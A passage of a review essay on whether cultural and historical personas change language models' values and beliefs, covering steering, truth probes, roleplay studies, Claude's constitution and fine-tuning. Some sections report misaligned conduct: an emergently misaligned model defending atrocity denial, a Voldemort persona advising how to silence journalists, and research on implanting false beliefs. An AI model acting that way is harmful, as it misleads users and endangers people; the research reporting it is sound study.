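The profiles can also be used to measure the model's default. When creative writing prompts named no country, 33.1% of Gemma's responses were closest to the United States profile and 26.9% to the United Kingdom profile. An index of this imbalance, which is 0 when all countries have equal shares, was 0.333. Naming a country in the prompt lowered it to 0.115, steering without naming one to 0.051, and doing both to 0.045.

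When two judge models compared the texts for cultural faithfulness, they preferred the steered text in 48% of comparisons and the text from prompts that named the country in 24%. Part of this advantage comes from the method, because for each country Khanuja and colleagues chose the weakest steering strength whose cultural score beat the prompt's. Steering also lost to prompting for some countries. For Egypt, it won only 5 of 25 comparisons and lost 11, but steering and naming the country together won 13 and lost 5.

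Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, found the same default using a different method. They wrote 9,261 scenarios from published descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands a host a wrapped birthday present, and the Indonesian norm is to open it later. They recorded the activations of three open models just before the answer, with and without a sentence such as "This interaction takes place in Indonesia."

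Naming the United States moved the activations least in all three models. The further a country's name moved them, the more it improved the model's advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across countries. Pairs of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey also tended to have similar activations, with weaker correlations of 0.28 to 0.52.

Naming the country raised the share of free-form advice that fitted the local norm from 40–52% to 58–75%, whereas demographic personas mostly failed to shift advice in the intended direction. But the sentence naming the country said where the event took place and didn't ask the model to be Indonesian, and a well-informed travel guide would also change their advice to suit the location.

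### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

The activations can also contain information that never appears in the reply. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested this in 18 open models using mythology, which has comparable roles in many traditions. The test covered 27 roles, such as the sun god, in ten cultures.

A probe trained to read a figure's culture from the model's activations was right 79% of the time on average, using sentences that contained the figure's name and role but not the culture. Given a role and culture, the models picked the right name from ten options 67% of the time on average, and produced it themselves 26% of the time. In every model, the most common outcome was that the probe identified the culture but the model failed to give the right name.

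Chelombitko and colleagues place the failure at the step that turns activations into words. Their patching results fit this: swapping activations between cultures changed the preferred name most in the last quarter of the layers. A simpler explanation is that a model can recognize a name without being able to recall it, just as many people could recognize Perun as a Slavic god but couldn't name one themselves. The probe used activations from a sentence that already contained the name, and a classifier given only the spelling would have been right about 60% of the time. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its answers almost never began with the same word, which looks more like guessing than like one dominant name displacing the right one.

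The multiple-choice results are better evidence that a model contains knowledge its free answers don't show. Phi-4 picked the right name for a culture 86% of the time in multiple choice but produced it only 31% of the time in free answers.

Arif and colleagues provide a clearer case, because they could restore the answer that the prompt had suppressed. They named the country and added a false norm, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of Llama's advice that fitted the real norm fell from 58.8% to 18.0%. When they prevented the rest of the model from reading the false sentence, the share rose to 58.0%. Blocking the sentence in just four of the 32 layers produced 73% of this recovery. The prompt had therefore overridden Llama's knowledge of the country without erasing it.

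A wrong sentence in an operator's cultural profile of a country can therefore outweigh what the model has learned about that country. The models processed true and false norms in the same layers, with little checking of either.

### From facts to values

Cultural facts, such as when Indonesians open presents, are different from values, such as caring about tradition. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to steer values along the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. They turned the map's ten survey questions into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. For the question about how important religion is, one dilemma describes a company that is considering whether to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change.

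They did not let the model write an answer. They read the scores it gave to the tokens "A" and "B" and converted them into a probability:

P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

z₊ is the score of the secular or self-expressive option, and z₋ is the score of the opposite option. For example, if z₊ is 2 and z₋ is 1, P is 0.73. The researchers averaged these probabilities, converted them to the scale of the original survey question and placed the model on the map.

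This conversion treats a 73% chance of supporting elective holidays as equivalent to a point 73% of the way towards calling God unimportant, but nobody has shown that the two are equivalent. In a check with 65 Vietnamese people, survey answers predicted choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten questions. For one of those six, the question about trust, the relation seems to have been the opposite of what was expected.

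Dang and colleagues found a value direction by recording the activations for each situation, followed first by one option and then by the other, and averaging the differences. No country appears in the situations or options. They added the resulting vector at four early or middle layers of small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as the target countries. They compared this method with a basic prompt ("You are a person born in India and live in India") and an advanced prompt, which gave the model a name and a list of the country's typical survey answers. They also tested a hybrid of the advanced prompt and the vector.

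The table shows the average distance from the people of India, Mexico and Vietnam.

| Model | Default | Basic prompt | Advanced prompt | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.54 | 3.42 | 2.25 | 1.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.16 | 1.68 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 3.46 | 3.31 | 2.92 | 0.51 |

The basic prompt, the usual form of cultural prompting, significantly improved results in only one of the 12 combinations of model and country, counting Denmark, while the advanced prompt did so in five. A nearly identical sentence had worked much better for GPT-4o on the questionnaire. The models here are much smaller than GPT-4o, so the contrast does not prove that cultural prompting fails in dilemmas, but it fits the weak carry-over in other tests.

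The two versions of the hybrid improved the match significantly in 22 of 24 cases, and the main version also beat the vector alone on average. But the comparison favours the hybrid, because the researchers tuned the steering strength for each country and did not tune the prompts. They chose the strength that brought the model closest to the survey results on separate training dilemmas. The advanced prompt also supplied the survey answers, including the one on the importance of God. The hybrid's success therefore shows that researchers can push a model's choices towards a known target, but it does not show that the model already held an accurate picture of India.

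Some of the supplied answers also look wrong. The profiles describe the Danish persona as "not very happy" and the Mexican one as "not at all happy", although people in both countries usually report high happiness. The scale for that question may have been reversed.

Steering also reduced performance outside the dilemmas. On a general knowledge test, the hybrid lowered Gemma's accuracy from 60.8% to 53.6% and Qwen's from 73.4% to 70.0%. The advanced prompt alone lowered Gemma's accuracy to 56.2%.

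### Why one axis moves the other

The vector for self-expression also made the models more or less secular, and the reverse. Dang and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means that only the intended value changed. With the vector alone, the ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. With the hybrid, Llama's ratio fell to 0.53, while Gemma's and Qwen's stayed above 0.7.

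The geometry of activations explains how this can happen. If v is the direction for self-expression and w the direction along which choices become more secular, then adding αv changes the secular score by roughly

α × (v · w)

The product v · w is zero when the directions v and w are at right angles. If they overlap, any strength α that changes one score also changes the other. The overlap probably comes from pretraining, because people who write in favour of gay rights or personal freedom also tend to express less religious views.

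Across human societies, positions on the two axes are also correlated, at 0.47 in the survey data. A model that became more self-expressive without becoming any more secular would fail to reproduce this pattern. Schwartz's circle, in which neighbouring values rise together, sets a similar standard. On this argument, coupled axes are a sign that the model has learned how values are related.

The argument is limited because the two axes may be more strongly coupled in the models than across countries. If both axes had the same spread, a correlation of 0.47 would predict a movement of about 0.47 on the second axis for each unit on the first, well below most of the models' ratios. This comparison is rough because the units may differ and the ratio also counts movements in the unexpected direction. The human correlation also describes national averages, so it does not show whether more secular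 people within Mexico are also more self-expressive.

Coupling is most harmful for countries that depart from the general pattern. The United States, for example, is more religious than most countries with similar self-expression values, so a vector that moves both values together would not match it. Denmark was the most difficult of the countries tested. The hybrid moved Gemma closer to Danes on the secular axis but further from them on self-expression, in family, work and legal dilemmas.

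The direction may not represent a single value. Adding a modest amount of the self-expression vector to Qwen moved its choices at work by 0.15 towards self-expression and its choices in legal dilemmas by 0.22 towards survival, and the overall change was almost zero. A person who favoured self-expression at work but survival in legal dilemmas would seem inconsistent, though laws and company rules can limit what anyone would choose.

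### Adopting a value or representing someone else's

A prompt changes a model's activations, and some of those changes affect its answers. But they don't show whether the model has adopted Indian values, for example, because it would also need to represent those values internally to predict what someone in India would choose.

Detecting a persona with a probe reveals little about where a named country acts inside the model. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had a small Gemma model write 270 introductions to academic articles as British or Chinese authors. A probe identified the assigned nationality from the activations with 96.8% accuracy, yet a comparison of grammar and vocabulary across the full texts found no significant difference between the nationalities. The activations came from the words the model wrote, but the model still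 had access to the prompt at each word, so the probe may have detected little more than a copy of the word "Chinese". With only 270 texts, the comparison could also have missed small differences in style.

Steering provides stronger evidence, because it shows that a direction in the model's activations can cause a choice. But Dang and colleagues derived their value vectors from text that named no countries, and they did not test whether telling a model that it is from India moves its activations along those vectors. Veselovsky and colleagues derived their country vectors from prompts that named a country, but the sentence naming it described the user, and the questions were mostly about names, cities and customs. Neither experiment shows whether giving a model a persona changes the values behind its advice.

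To test whether a model adopts a culture's values or only performs them, an experiment could measure how far a cultural persona shifts the model's activations along a value direction, then cancel that shift and see whether the advice returns to the default. It would also need a control prompt that has the model predict an Indian person's choice. If predicting the choice produced the same shift as speaking as that person, the shift would not be evidence of adoption. If the shift appeared only under the persona, and in advice as well as in survey answers, adoption would be more plausible, although a thorough performance might produce the same result. Values make this hard to settle because no answer is correct for everyone. Factual claims are easier because researchers can compare what the model says under a persona with a probe for what it treats as true.

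## Whether a model believes what its persona says

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through space in a substance called the luminiferous aether. Answering as itself, the same model will say that physicists gave up this idea long ago. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such a role changes what the model represents as true or only what it says. They use "belief" as shorthand for what their tests detect and don't claim that models literally hold beliefs. Their personas are historical, but like cultural personas, they rely on a short instruction to speak as someone with a different outlook.

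### Falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted

The main experiment used 15 personas: ten real people, including Thucydides, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote sets of 120 statements that differ in whether they are true and whether the persona would have accepted them. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

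| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The key comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood, which the researchers matched by topic. A model that knows modern science should represent both as false. If playing Darwin changes only the model's words, its internal response to both should change equally, but if it changes the model's beliefs, the model should come to represent the claim about the aether as truer than the claim about the Sun.

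To measure this, they trained a truth probe on activations from 800 true and 800 false statements, with no persona in force. The probe computes a score s from an activation h:

s = w · h + b

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means the probe classifies the statement as true. In layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, simple truths, such as that the Sun is larger than the Moon, score about +2, which corresponds to an estimated 88% probability of being true. On kinds of statements it wasn't trained on, the probe ranked a true statement above a false one about 85% of the time.

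The "protection gap" is the change in score for falsehoods the persona would accept, minus the change for those it would reject. A positive gap means that the persona shifts scores in favour of the falsehoods it would accept.

### How far the truth scores moved

Judging by Llama's answers, the system prompt worked very well. Llama answered as the persona every time it was asked about details such as its name, birthplace and era, and a judge model rated its answers to broader questions 59 out of 100 for being in character.

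The model's truth scores changed much less. In layer 30, the prompt lowered the average score by 0.91 for accepted falsehoods and by 1.88 for rejected ones, a gap of 0.97. In layer 56, where the paper compares all the methods, the gap for prompting was 0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas.

These units are log-odds, so a gap of 0.86 multiplies the probe's odds that a statement is true by e^0.86, or about 2.4. If the probe gave a rejected falsehood a 10% chance of being true, it would give about 21% to an accepted falsehood that started at the same probability.

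Sturgeon and colleagues still call the shift small. The accepted falsehoods moved away from truth, though less than the others did, and their average stayed on the false side of the probe's boundary. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the gap for prompting was 0.033 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, and only nine of the 15 personas had a positive gap.

The argument from the boundary is weak because the prompt lowered every kind of score. Scores for simple facts that are true in any era fell by 2.38, so a fact that started at +2 would also have ended on the false side. In their post about the paper, Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the zero point moves between settings, so they rely on the gap instead.

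The shift in Llama may not be so small relative to other statements. In one of the paper's comparisons, true statements that the persona would accept averaged +0.41 and accepted falsehoods averaged −1.10, a distance of about 1.5. The system prompt lowered those truths by 1.61 and the falsehoods by 0.91. If the figures are comparable, that difference of 0.70 would close nearly half of the distance. The choice of layer also matters. In the data released with *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, all 15 personas had a positive gap in layer 20 of Qwen under a system prompt. These results make the direction of the effect more certain than its size.

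Much of the effect may also depend little on the particular person. In another version of the experiment, the model read 32 questions and answers about the persona's life that never gave the name. Llama's gap in layer 30 was 0.88 with these biographies and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. With facts from the other personas' lives it was 0.67, about three-quarters of the gap with the right biography. Qwen showed no such effect with facts from other personas' lives. A cultural prompt could have the same problem if naming Egypt made a model more receptive to the values of any non-Western country.

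The personas also failed to make modern truths look false. A Darwin persona should reject continental drift, for example, but scores for such truths did not fall significantly more than scores for truths Darwin would accept. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily represent what a persona would endorse than everything it would have to deny. The two sets of truths were not closely matched by topic, so this result is less secure than the protection gap.

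### Standing by a claim under pressure

A probe is only one way to look for belief. Slocum and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, judge how deeply a model holds a belief by whether it applies the belief in related contexts, keeps it under pressure and represents it internally much as it represents real knowledge. Sturgeon and colleagues adapted all three tests to personas. To apply pressure, they put a false claim in the model's previous reply and followed it with the user message "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model then decided whether the model's next reply defended the claim.

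They compared prompting and biographical examples with three kinds of training:

- In-character fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in the persona's voice.
- Open Character Training is a more elaborate method for training a character into a model's weights from a written description of its traits.
- Emergent misalignment is what happens when training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It involves no assigned persona.

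The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The protection gaps come from layer 56.

| Method | Answers as the persona | Worldview rating | Protection gap | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples | 50% | 30 | +0.46 | at most 14% |
| System prompt | 100% | 59 | +0.86 | at most 14% |
| In-character fine-tuning | 98% | 87 | +0.93 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | – | – | +0.56 | 62% |
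| Emergent misalignment | – | – | – | 56% |

The paper shows the defend rate for prompting only as a bar in a chart. The upper limit of 14% follows from the finding that models defended the persona's claims more often under deeper methods, since fine-tuning is deeper than either kind of prompting. The models almost never defended falsehoods that the persona would have rejected, so the little commitment they showed was selective.

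Training does not guarantee depth. In-character fine-tuning gave the model a more convincing voice than prompting did, but the model still gave up most of its claims. Open Character Training made it defend them more than four times as often. Unlike the lighter methods, Open Character Training also raised the truth scores of falsehoods the persona would accept and lowered those of truths the persona would reject. Its protection gap in the table is still smaller than prompting's, but those gaps come from a probe fitted to the original model, and training can change how a model represents truth. The gap alone is therefore a poor measure of depth. After Open Character Training, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how the researchers fitted and calibrated the probe.

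The misaligned model was tested on different claims, including Holocaust denial and praise for dictators. Its probe scores for false claims denying historical atrocities rose by 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 1. When it was asked a question whose answer depended on a false claim it had just made, it reasoned from that claim 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the model fine-tuned on in-character answers.

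The amount of training does not explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model on about 7,000 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, matching the amount of medical advice used to train the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended only 3% of its claims, compared with 46% for the misaligned model. A general tendency to defend any answer explains part of the difference, because the misaligned models also defended false claims about harmless subjects, such as which mountain is the tallest. It cannot explain all of it, though, since the misaligned Llama defended 55% of false claims but only 35% of ordinary true ones.

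That 35% is a reason for caution about the test itself. If a model abandons most of its true statements when a user mentions experts, then abandoning a false statement is weak evidence that the model never believed it.

The persona's temperament also matters. The prompt had described Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin stayed in character and replied that the question was "quite beyond my competence". Sturgeon and colleagues take such replies as a sign of weak commitment to the claim, but a modest naturalist might well defer to physicists. A boastful character could defend the same claim without believing it any more deeply. Rates varied widely between personas, with a mean of 14% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

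Personas can also fade even when nobody challenges them. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models in long dialogues and found that they gradually drifted back to their default behaviour. A cultural persona that produces the expected questionnaire answers at the start of a conversation might therefore have much less influence by the end.

### Truth, plausibility and pretended belief

A truth probe, trained to separate true statements from false ones, may instead learn how plausible a statement sounds, because true statements are more common in writing. "The aether transmits light" is a likely sentence in a text by a Victorian naturalist, and a prompt to play Darwin could raise the probe's score for it for that reason alone.

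Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found evidence against its simplest version. Without a persona, accepted and rejected falsehoods scored almost the same, although the accepted ones must once have appeared in many serious books. A second probe, trained to tell the two kinds apart, was right 95% of the time, but its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's. So the truth probe normally detects something other than what the persona would endorse. Plausibility in context could still have an effect, because the prompt changes which sentences are likely to follow. If plausibility is the cause, even the modest protection gap overstates the change in belief.

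The probe scores are weakly related to behaviour. The fine-tuned personas were more likely to defend statements whose scores had risen more, with a correlation of 0.15.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is playing the role of a believer, which is a more basic objection to all of these tests. A model that played the role well enough would defend the claim, reason from it and perhaps produce the same activations as a believer. The post suggests testing harmful beliefs, because models may refuse to pretend to hold them. By that standard, the misaligned models' defence of atrocities is stronger evidence of belief than a persona's defence of the aether.

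Even a belief learned in training can depend on a persona. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a model was trained on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain falsehood. The model then acted as if it believed the falsehood only when the system prompt identified it as Qwen3. The training had apparently taught the model something about a character called Qwen3, much as the persona selection model would predict.

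### Why values may behave differently

Sturgeon and colleagues' results support a limited conclusion about cultural prompts. A model can speak fluently as a persona while its representation of the physical world stays mostly intact. Its values could still change more deeply, because nothing the model has learned about physics or history contradicts the view that grown children should follow their parents' wishes, whereas a claim about the aether conflicts with what it has learned about light. A probe trained on facts may also miss a change of values, because value judgements have no agreed answer to label as "true".

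The researchers gave the misaligned models moral statements as well as factual ones, labelling the decent position true and its opposite false. In Llama, the training raised the probe's truth scores by only 0.03 for endorsements of violence and by 0.05 for other immoral statements, such as that torturing animals for entertainment is acceptable. Scores for the neutral factual controls rose by 0.01. By this measure, the model's views on violence had barely changed, yet it defended false and immoral claims at high rates in every category.

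Prompts can change how a model responds to value-laden requests. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *Personascope* (2026), measured separately how fully a model takes on a persona's identity and how far its conduct drifts towards harm. GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whether the persona came from examples or from a system prompt. When a user asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused to help, while the version with the system prompt advised turning the public against them. The Voldemort persona was at least as robust with a system prompt as with fine-tuning. The system prompt also caused a large change in the conduct of Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose truth scores Sturgeon and colleagues found hard to shift.

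A Marie Curie persona, by contrast, changed the model's identity deeply but caused almost no drift. The drift score counts only movement towards harm, so it would not detect a shift towards more traditional or more individualist values. Models also differ in how readily they take on a persona. With the Voldemort system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 for depth of identity and Llama scored 0.96.

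The closest evidence from inside a model comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a model choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, calculated how strongly it preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict those preferences from the model's activations. Because the probe is trained on preferences calculated from the model's own choices, it doesn't need statements labelled true or false.

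They trained the probe without a persona, then applied it to personas with different preferences. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 points above them under an evil persona. A separate text-analysis model given the same conversations showed no such reversal, so the words alone do not easily explain it. Under every persona tested, they could also control which of two tasks Gemma chose by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other.

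Political personas, which are closer to cultural ones, gave mixed results. Telling the larger Qwen 3.5 122B that it was a Democrat or a Republican reversed which side's statements scored higher. In Gemma, the Democratic persona produced a large difference between the two sides' scores, and the Republican persona produced almost none. However, Qwen did not show the full reversal on harmful tasks, and adding the direction to its activations did not control its choices.

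A prompt can therefore change an internal signal that guides choices, at least in Gemma. This change looks deeper than the change in factual belief, although the two experiments used different models and probes. The signal could still represent only what the character would like, and the model could have no preferences of its own apart from the role. Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a common set of preferences underlying all the personas, which fits the role-play view.

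Broader measures of persona activations add little evidence about belief. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) compared about 2,000 prompted personas and found that those with similar activations tended to give similar answers to situational questions, some of them based on Schwartz's values. One test was to identify which of two personas made choices more like a third one's. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary distance between activations gave the right answer 60% of the time and the paper's own measure 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about a persona's choices, but that does not show that the persona holds the values.

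### The same experiment for cultural values

An equivalent test for culture could keep Sturgeon and colleagues' central comparison but use the model's default judgement in place of truth. Suppose that people in some country say that grown children should follow their parents' wishes when choosing a career, but reject the idea that parents should control their children's salaries. If a model by default rejects both ideas about equally strongly, they can stand in for the aether and the orbiting Sun. A cultural persona that changes the model's values should make the first idea more acceptable to the model, but not the second.

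Researchers would need many such pairs, along with survey data showing which statements the country's people endorse. They could train a probe on the model's unprompted choices, as Gilg and colleagues did, and check whether the persona raises the scores of the endorsed statements more than those of the matched ones. They would also need to check whether it lowers the scores of statements that the model accepts by default but the country's people reject. Testing personas from other countries would show whether the effect is specific to that country, as the mixed biographies did for Darwin.

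The behavioural tests would also need adjusting. "Many experts disagree" makes little sense as an objection to a value. A user could instead give a reason for the opposite view, and the researchers could compare how often the persona and the default assistant change their position. The researchers could also ask the model to advise someone whose parents oppose a job abroad, instead of asking a question that depends on a false claim. If the model holds the value it stated earlier, it should give weight to the parents' wishes without being reminded of that statement. The researchers would again need a forecasting prompt as a control.

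Nobody appears to have run this experiment with a cultural persona. Dang and colleagues came close with their steering experiment. They caution that treating national averages as the correct answer makes a partial view of a culture the standard. Matched pairs would not remove that problem. Gilg and colleagues have the more suitable probe and have tried it on political personas, but not on national ones or with survey data from other countries.

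## Customizing a model's values by prompt or by training

Cultural prompting is the simplest form of customizable alignment, which means letting users, operators or communities adjust a model's values within limits set by its developer. This requires a property that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues named steerable pluralism in 2024, which is the ability to answer faithfully from whichever perspective somebody selects. Steerable pluralism differs from Overton pluralism, in which one reply lays out the range of reasonable answers, and from distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. Answering faithfully is the demanding part, since a model that fills in a questionnaire as an Egyptian would but gives everyone the same advice is steerable only on questionnaires.

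How much people can adjust a model's values depends on their access to the model. A user can write messages, which affect one conversation. An operator can write the system prompt, which affects every conversation in its product, and can also fine-tune the model if the developer offers that service. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can retrain it or steer its activations. Only the developer controls the original training, and therefore the model's default values.

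### Does training set a floor under a model's values?

One study concludes that the developer's choices leave others little room to change a model's values. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, argues that this training creates a "value floor", a minimum commitment to certain values that holds however a user frames the conversation.

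The study used 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree strongly. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, answered each one five times as a survey question and once as a request for advice. For example, the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable became a letter from a father whose 19-year-old son has come out. The father's parents want him to tell the boy that homosexuality is wrong, and his wife wants to support their son. Pourdavood then repeated all the letters with the opening "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Bangladesh and Nigeria. A second copy of Claude rated the advice in each of the 715 replies on the original survey scale. A human rater checked 40 of the replies and agreed closely with Claude's ratings.

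When the prompt named no country, Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th at 0.77, and Libya came last at 0.28. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

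Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds, but the study compares one respondent's answers with national averages. For example, a question about having drug addicts as neighbors has only two answers, scored 1 and 2, and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64. Claude answered 2, as did 64% of people in the most tolerant country. Any respondent who always gives the same answer falls outside the range, whichever answer it is. When the study combined questions to place Claude on the cultural map, Claude scored 1.881 for self-expression, close to Denmark's 1.869.

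The main evidence for a floor is how little the country's name changed the advice. Pourdavood measured the change with Cohen's d:

d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

The effect sizes ranged from −0.17 for Bangladesh to 0.09 for France. None was statistically significant, and all were smaller in magnitude than 0.2, which by convention counts as a small effect. These values could understate the effect because the survey's scales point in different directions. Advice closer to Bangladeshi opinion would probably score lower on homosexuality and higher on the death penalty, and averaging would partly cancel the two changes.

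Counting the changes keeps them from cancelling out. Among 545 pairs of question and country, the score changed in 138, or 25%. It moved towards the country's average in 83 of these and away from it in 55, a net gain in about 5% of all pairs. Even this may overstate the effect of naming a country, because each pair compares two single replies generated with a high randomness setting, and some scores would have changed without any country in the prompt. Also, where a default answer is more extreme than every national average, any change is a move towards the named country. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Claude Sonnet 4 took nearly the same position on these dilemmas wherever the user was writing from.

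Replies that take the same position can give different advice. The father of a gay son in a country whose laws punish gay people might need a warning about whom not to tell. Replies with and without that warning could both score as supporting the son, so the survey scale would not measure the difference. The style of the advice varied more by subject than by country. Claude gave a clear recommendation in 80% of replies about gender and family but in only 13% of those about moral questions such as abortion. It explicitly left the matter to the user's own culture or values in 3.5% of all replies.

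### What removing the system prompt can show

Claude answered the survey questions with a system prompt telling it to select the option that best represented its view. Pourdavood removed this prompt to check whether it had created the values. Refusals rose from 14.9% of answers to 44.4%, mostly on questions about religion and unwelcome neighbors. On the 33 questions that Claude answered both ways, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98. The largest difference was on the justifiability of prostitution, where Claude's rating rose from 5 to 7 out of 10.

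This shows that the survey instruction mostly made Claude willing to answer and did little to shape its answers. It does not show that prompts cannot change Claude's values, because neither the deleted prompt nor the letters asked for different ones. "I'm writing to you from Egypt" only tells Claude where the user is. Pourdavood acknowledges that the cue was minimal and that a persona, or an instruction to respect the user's cultural norms, might have a larger effect. To find the limit of what prompts can change, somebody would have to test stronger ones and record where Claude's answers stopped changing.

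Other experiments with Claude give mixed evidence for a floor. In Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison, a persona brought Claude Sonnet 4.6 no closer to people's answers than mentioning the user's country did, as we would expect if there were a floor. But a forecasting prompt did no better, even though forecasting doesn't require a change of values. In Won and Hu's test, the language of the conversation clearly changed at least some of Claude Opus 4.6's advice.

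The role of the constitution is also uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave survey answers that correlated at 0.96 with Sonnet's, but the two share a developer and probably much of their training. The study included no model trained without a constitution. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, Chinese models also landed in the self-expression half of the map, so a model can lean that way without Anthropic's constitution. The principles that Pourdavood matched to the survey questions come from an early version, which Anthropic replaced in January 2026 with a 79-page document, according to Abiri (2026) in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*.

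### Detailed personas and learned prompts

An obvious next step is to use personas that include more than the name of a country. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had a language model write 93,312 personas, one for every combination of ten characteristics such as religiosity, trust, national pride and attitudes to gender equality. Each persona had a name, a job, a short biography and an explicit description of the person's attitudes. A second model then answered questionnaires as each persona.

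Detailed personas can move a model's survey answers a long way. The model's default answers were secular and self-expressive, but with personas they spread over a much wider area of the cultural map than national averages do. However, the map is based on questions about happiness, trust, pride and religion, and the personas already included answers to most of them. A model told that someone is very happy and trusts most people only has to repeat that. All the tests were questionnaires, including one on moral judgments, so they don't show what advice the model would give when playing such a persona.

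A learned soft prompt contains no words at all. A model converts every token it reads into a list of numbers, and a soft prompt is a short series of such lists that software has tuned to produce a desired result. The software places it in front of the ordinary prompt and leaves the weights alone. Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, used ten artificial tokens per country and found them by a method modelled on evolution:

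1. Start with seven candidate soft prompts.
2. Have the model answer Hofstede's questionnaire with each one, and compute its scores on the six dimensions.
3. Measure the error, which is the average absolute difference between those scores and the country's published scores.
4. Combine and alter the candidates, favoring those with smaller errors, and repeat for up to 50 rounds.

They tested four small models on Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. The error fell in 15 of the 16 model-country pairs, including a drop from 37.1 to 7.7 points for one Llama model on Saudi Arabia. A large improvement was to be expected, because the search minimized this same error on the same questions. Also, when the software could not read an answer, the scoring counted it as the middle option, which could reward a soft prompt for producing garbled replies.

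Results were mixed on the World Values Survey, which was not used in the search. An ordinary prompt with handwritten examples of the culture had a smaller error than the soft prompt in nine of the 16 pairs of model and country, including all four for Saudi Arabia. Masoud and colleagues also had three OpenAI models compare replies with and without the soft prompt to 30 requests per country, ten of which described a scenario. For most pairs, these models chose the reply with the soft prompt in most comparisons. This is the closest any of these methods came to a test of advice. But the models were choosing the more "culturally appropriate" reply, and a language model may give that label to a stereotype. No Saudi or Indian people judged the replies.

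### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects last without a special prompt, unlike those of a persona prompt. However, it does not guarantee that the model learns the intended values.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik, which has 11 billion weights, and a Chinese Qwen model with 4 billion. They used LoRA, which saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. For each model, they picked the five personas whose answers differed most from those of real people with the same country, sex, age and education. Bielik's five were all American and Qwen's were all Chinese. They trained the models on the real groups' most common answers to about 200 survey questions on subjects other than religion, and tested them on one question left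 out of training: "How important is God in your life?"

Training improved the match for all five of Bielik's American personas and cut their average error by 16.8%. For instance, 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education gave God the maximum score of 10, but before training, Bielik answered 5 in 90% of its runs as such a man. Training raised its answers and cut the error from 0.365 to 0.289, where 0 is a perfect match. Qwen's error grew for four of its five Chinese personas, and the average change across all five was a 13.9% increase.

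The side effects of the training cast doubt on Czolgowski and Iyasele's view that Bielik improved because it learned something about Americans that transferred to religion. Bielik's answers also rose for personas from other countries. They became more accurate for 20 of 23 Slovak personas, since Slovaks are moderately religious, and less accurate for 20 of 23 Chinese ones. Bielik's five worst personas were all American before the training and all older Chinese people afterwards.

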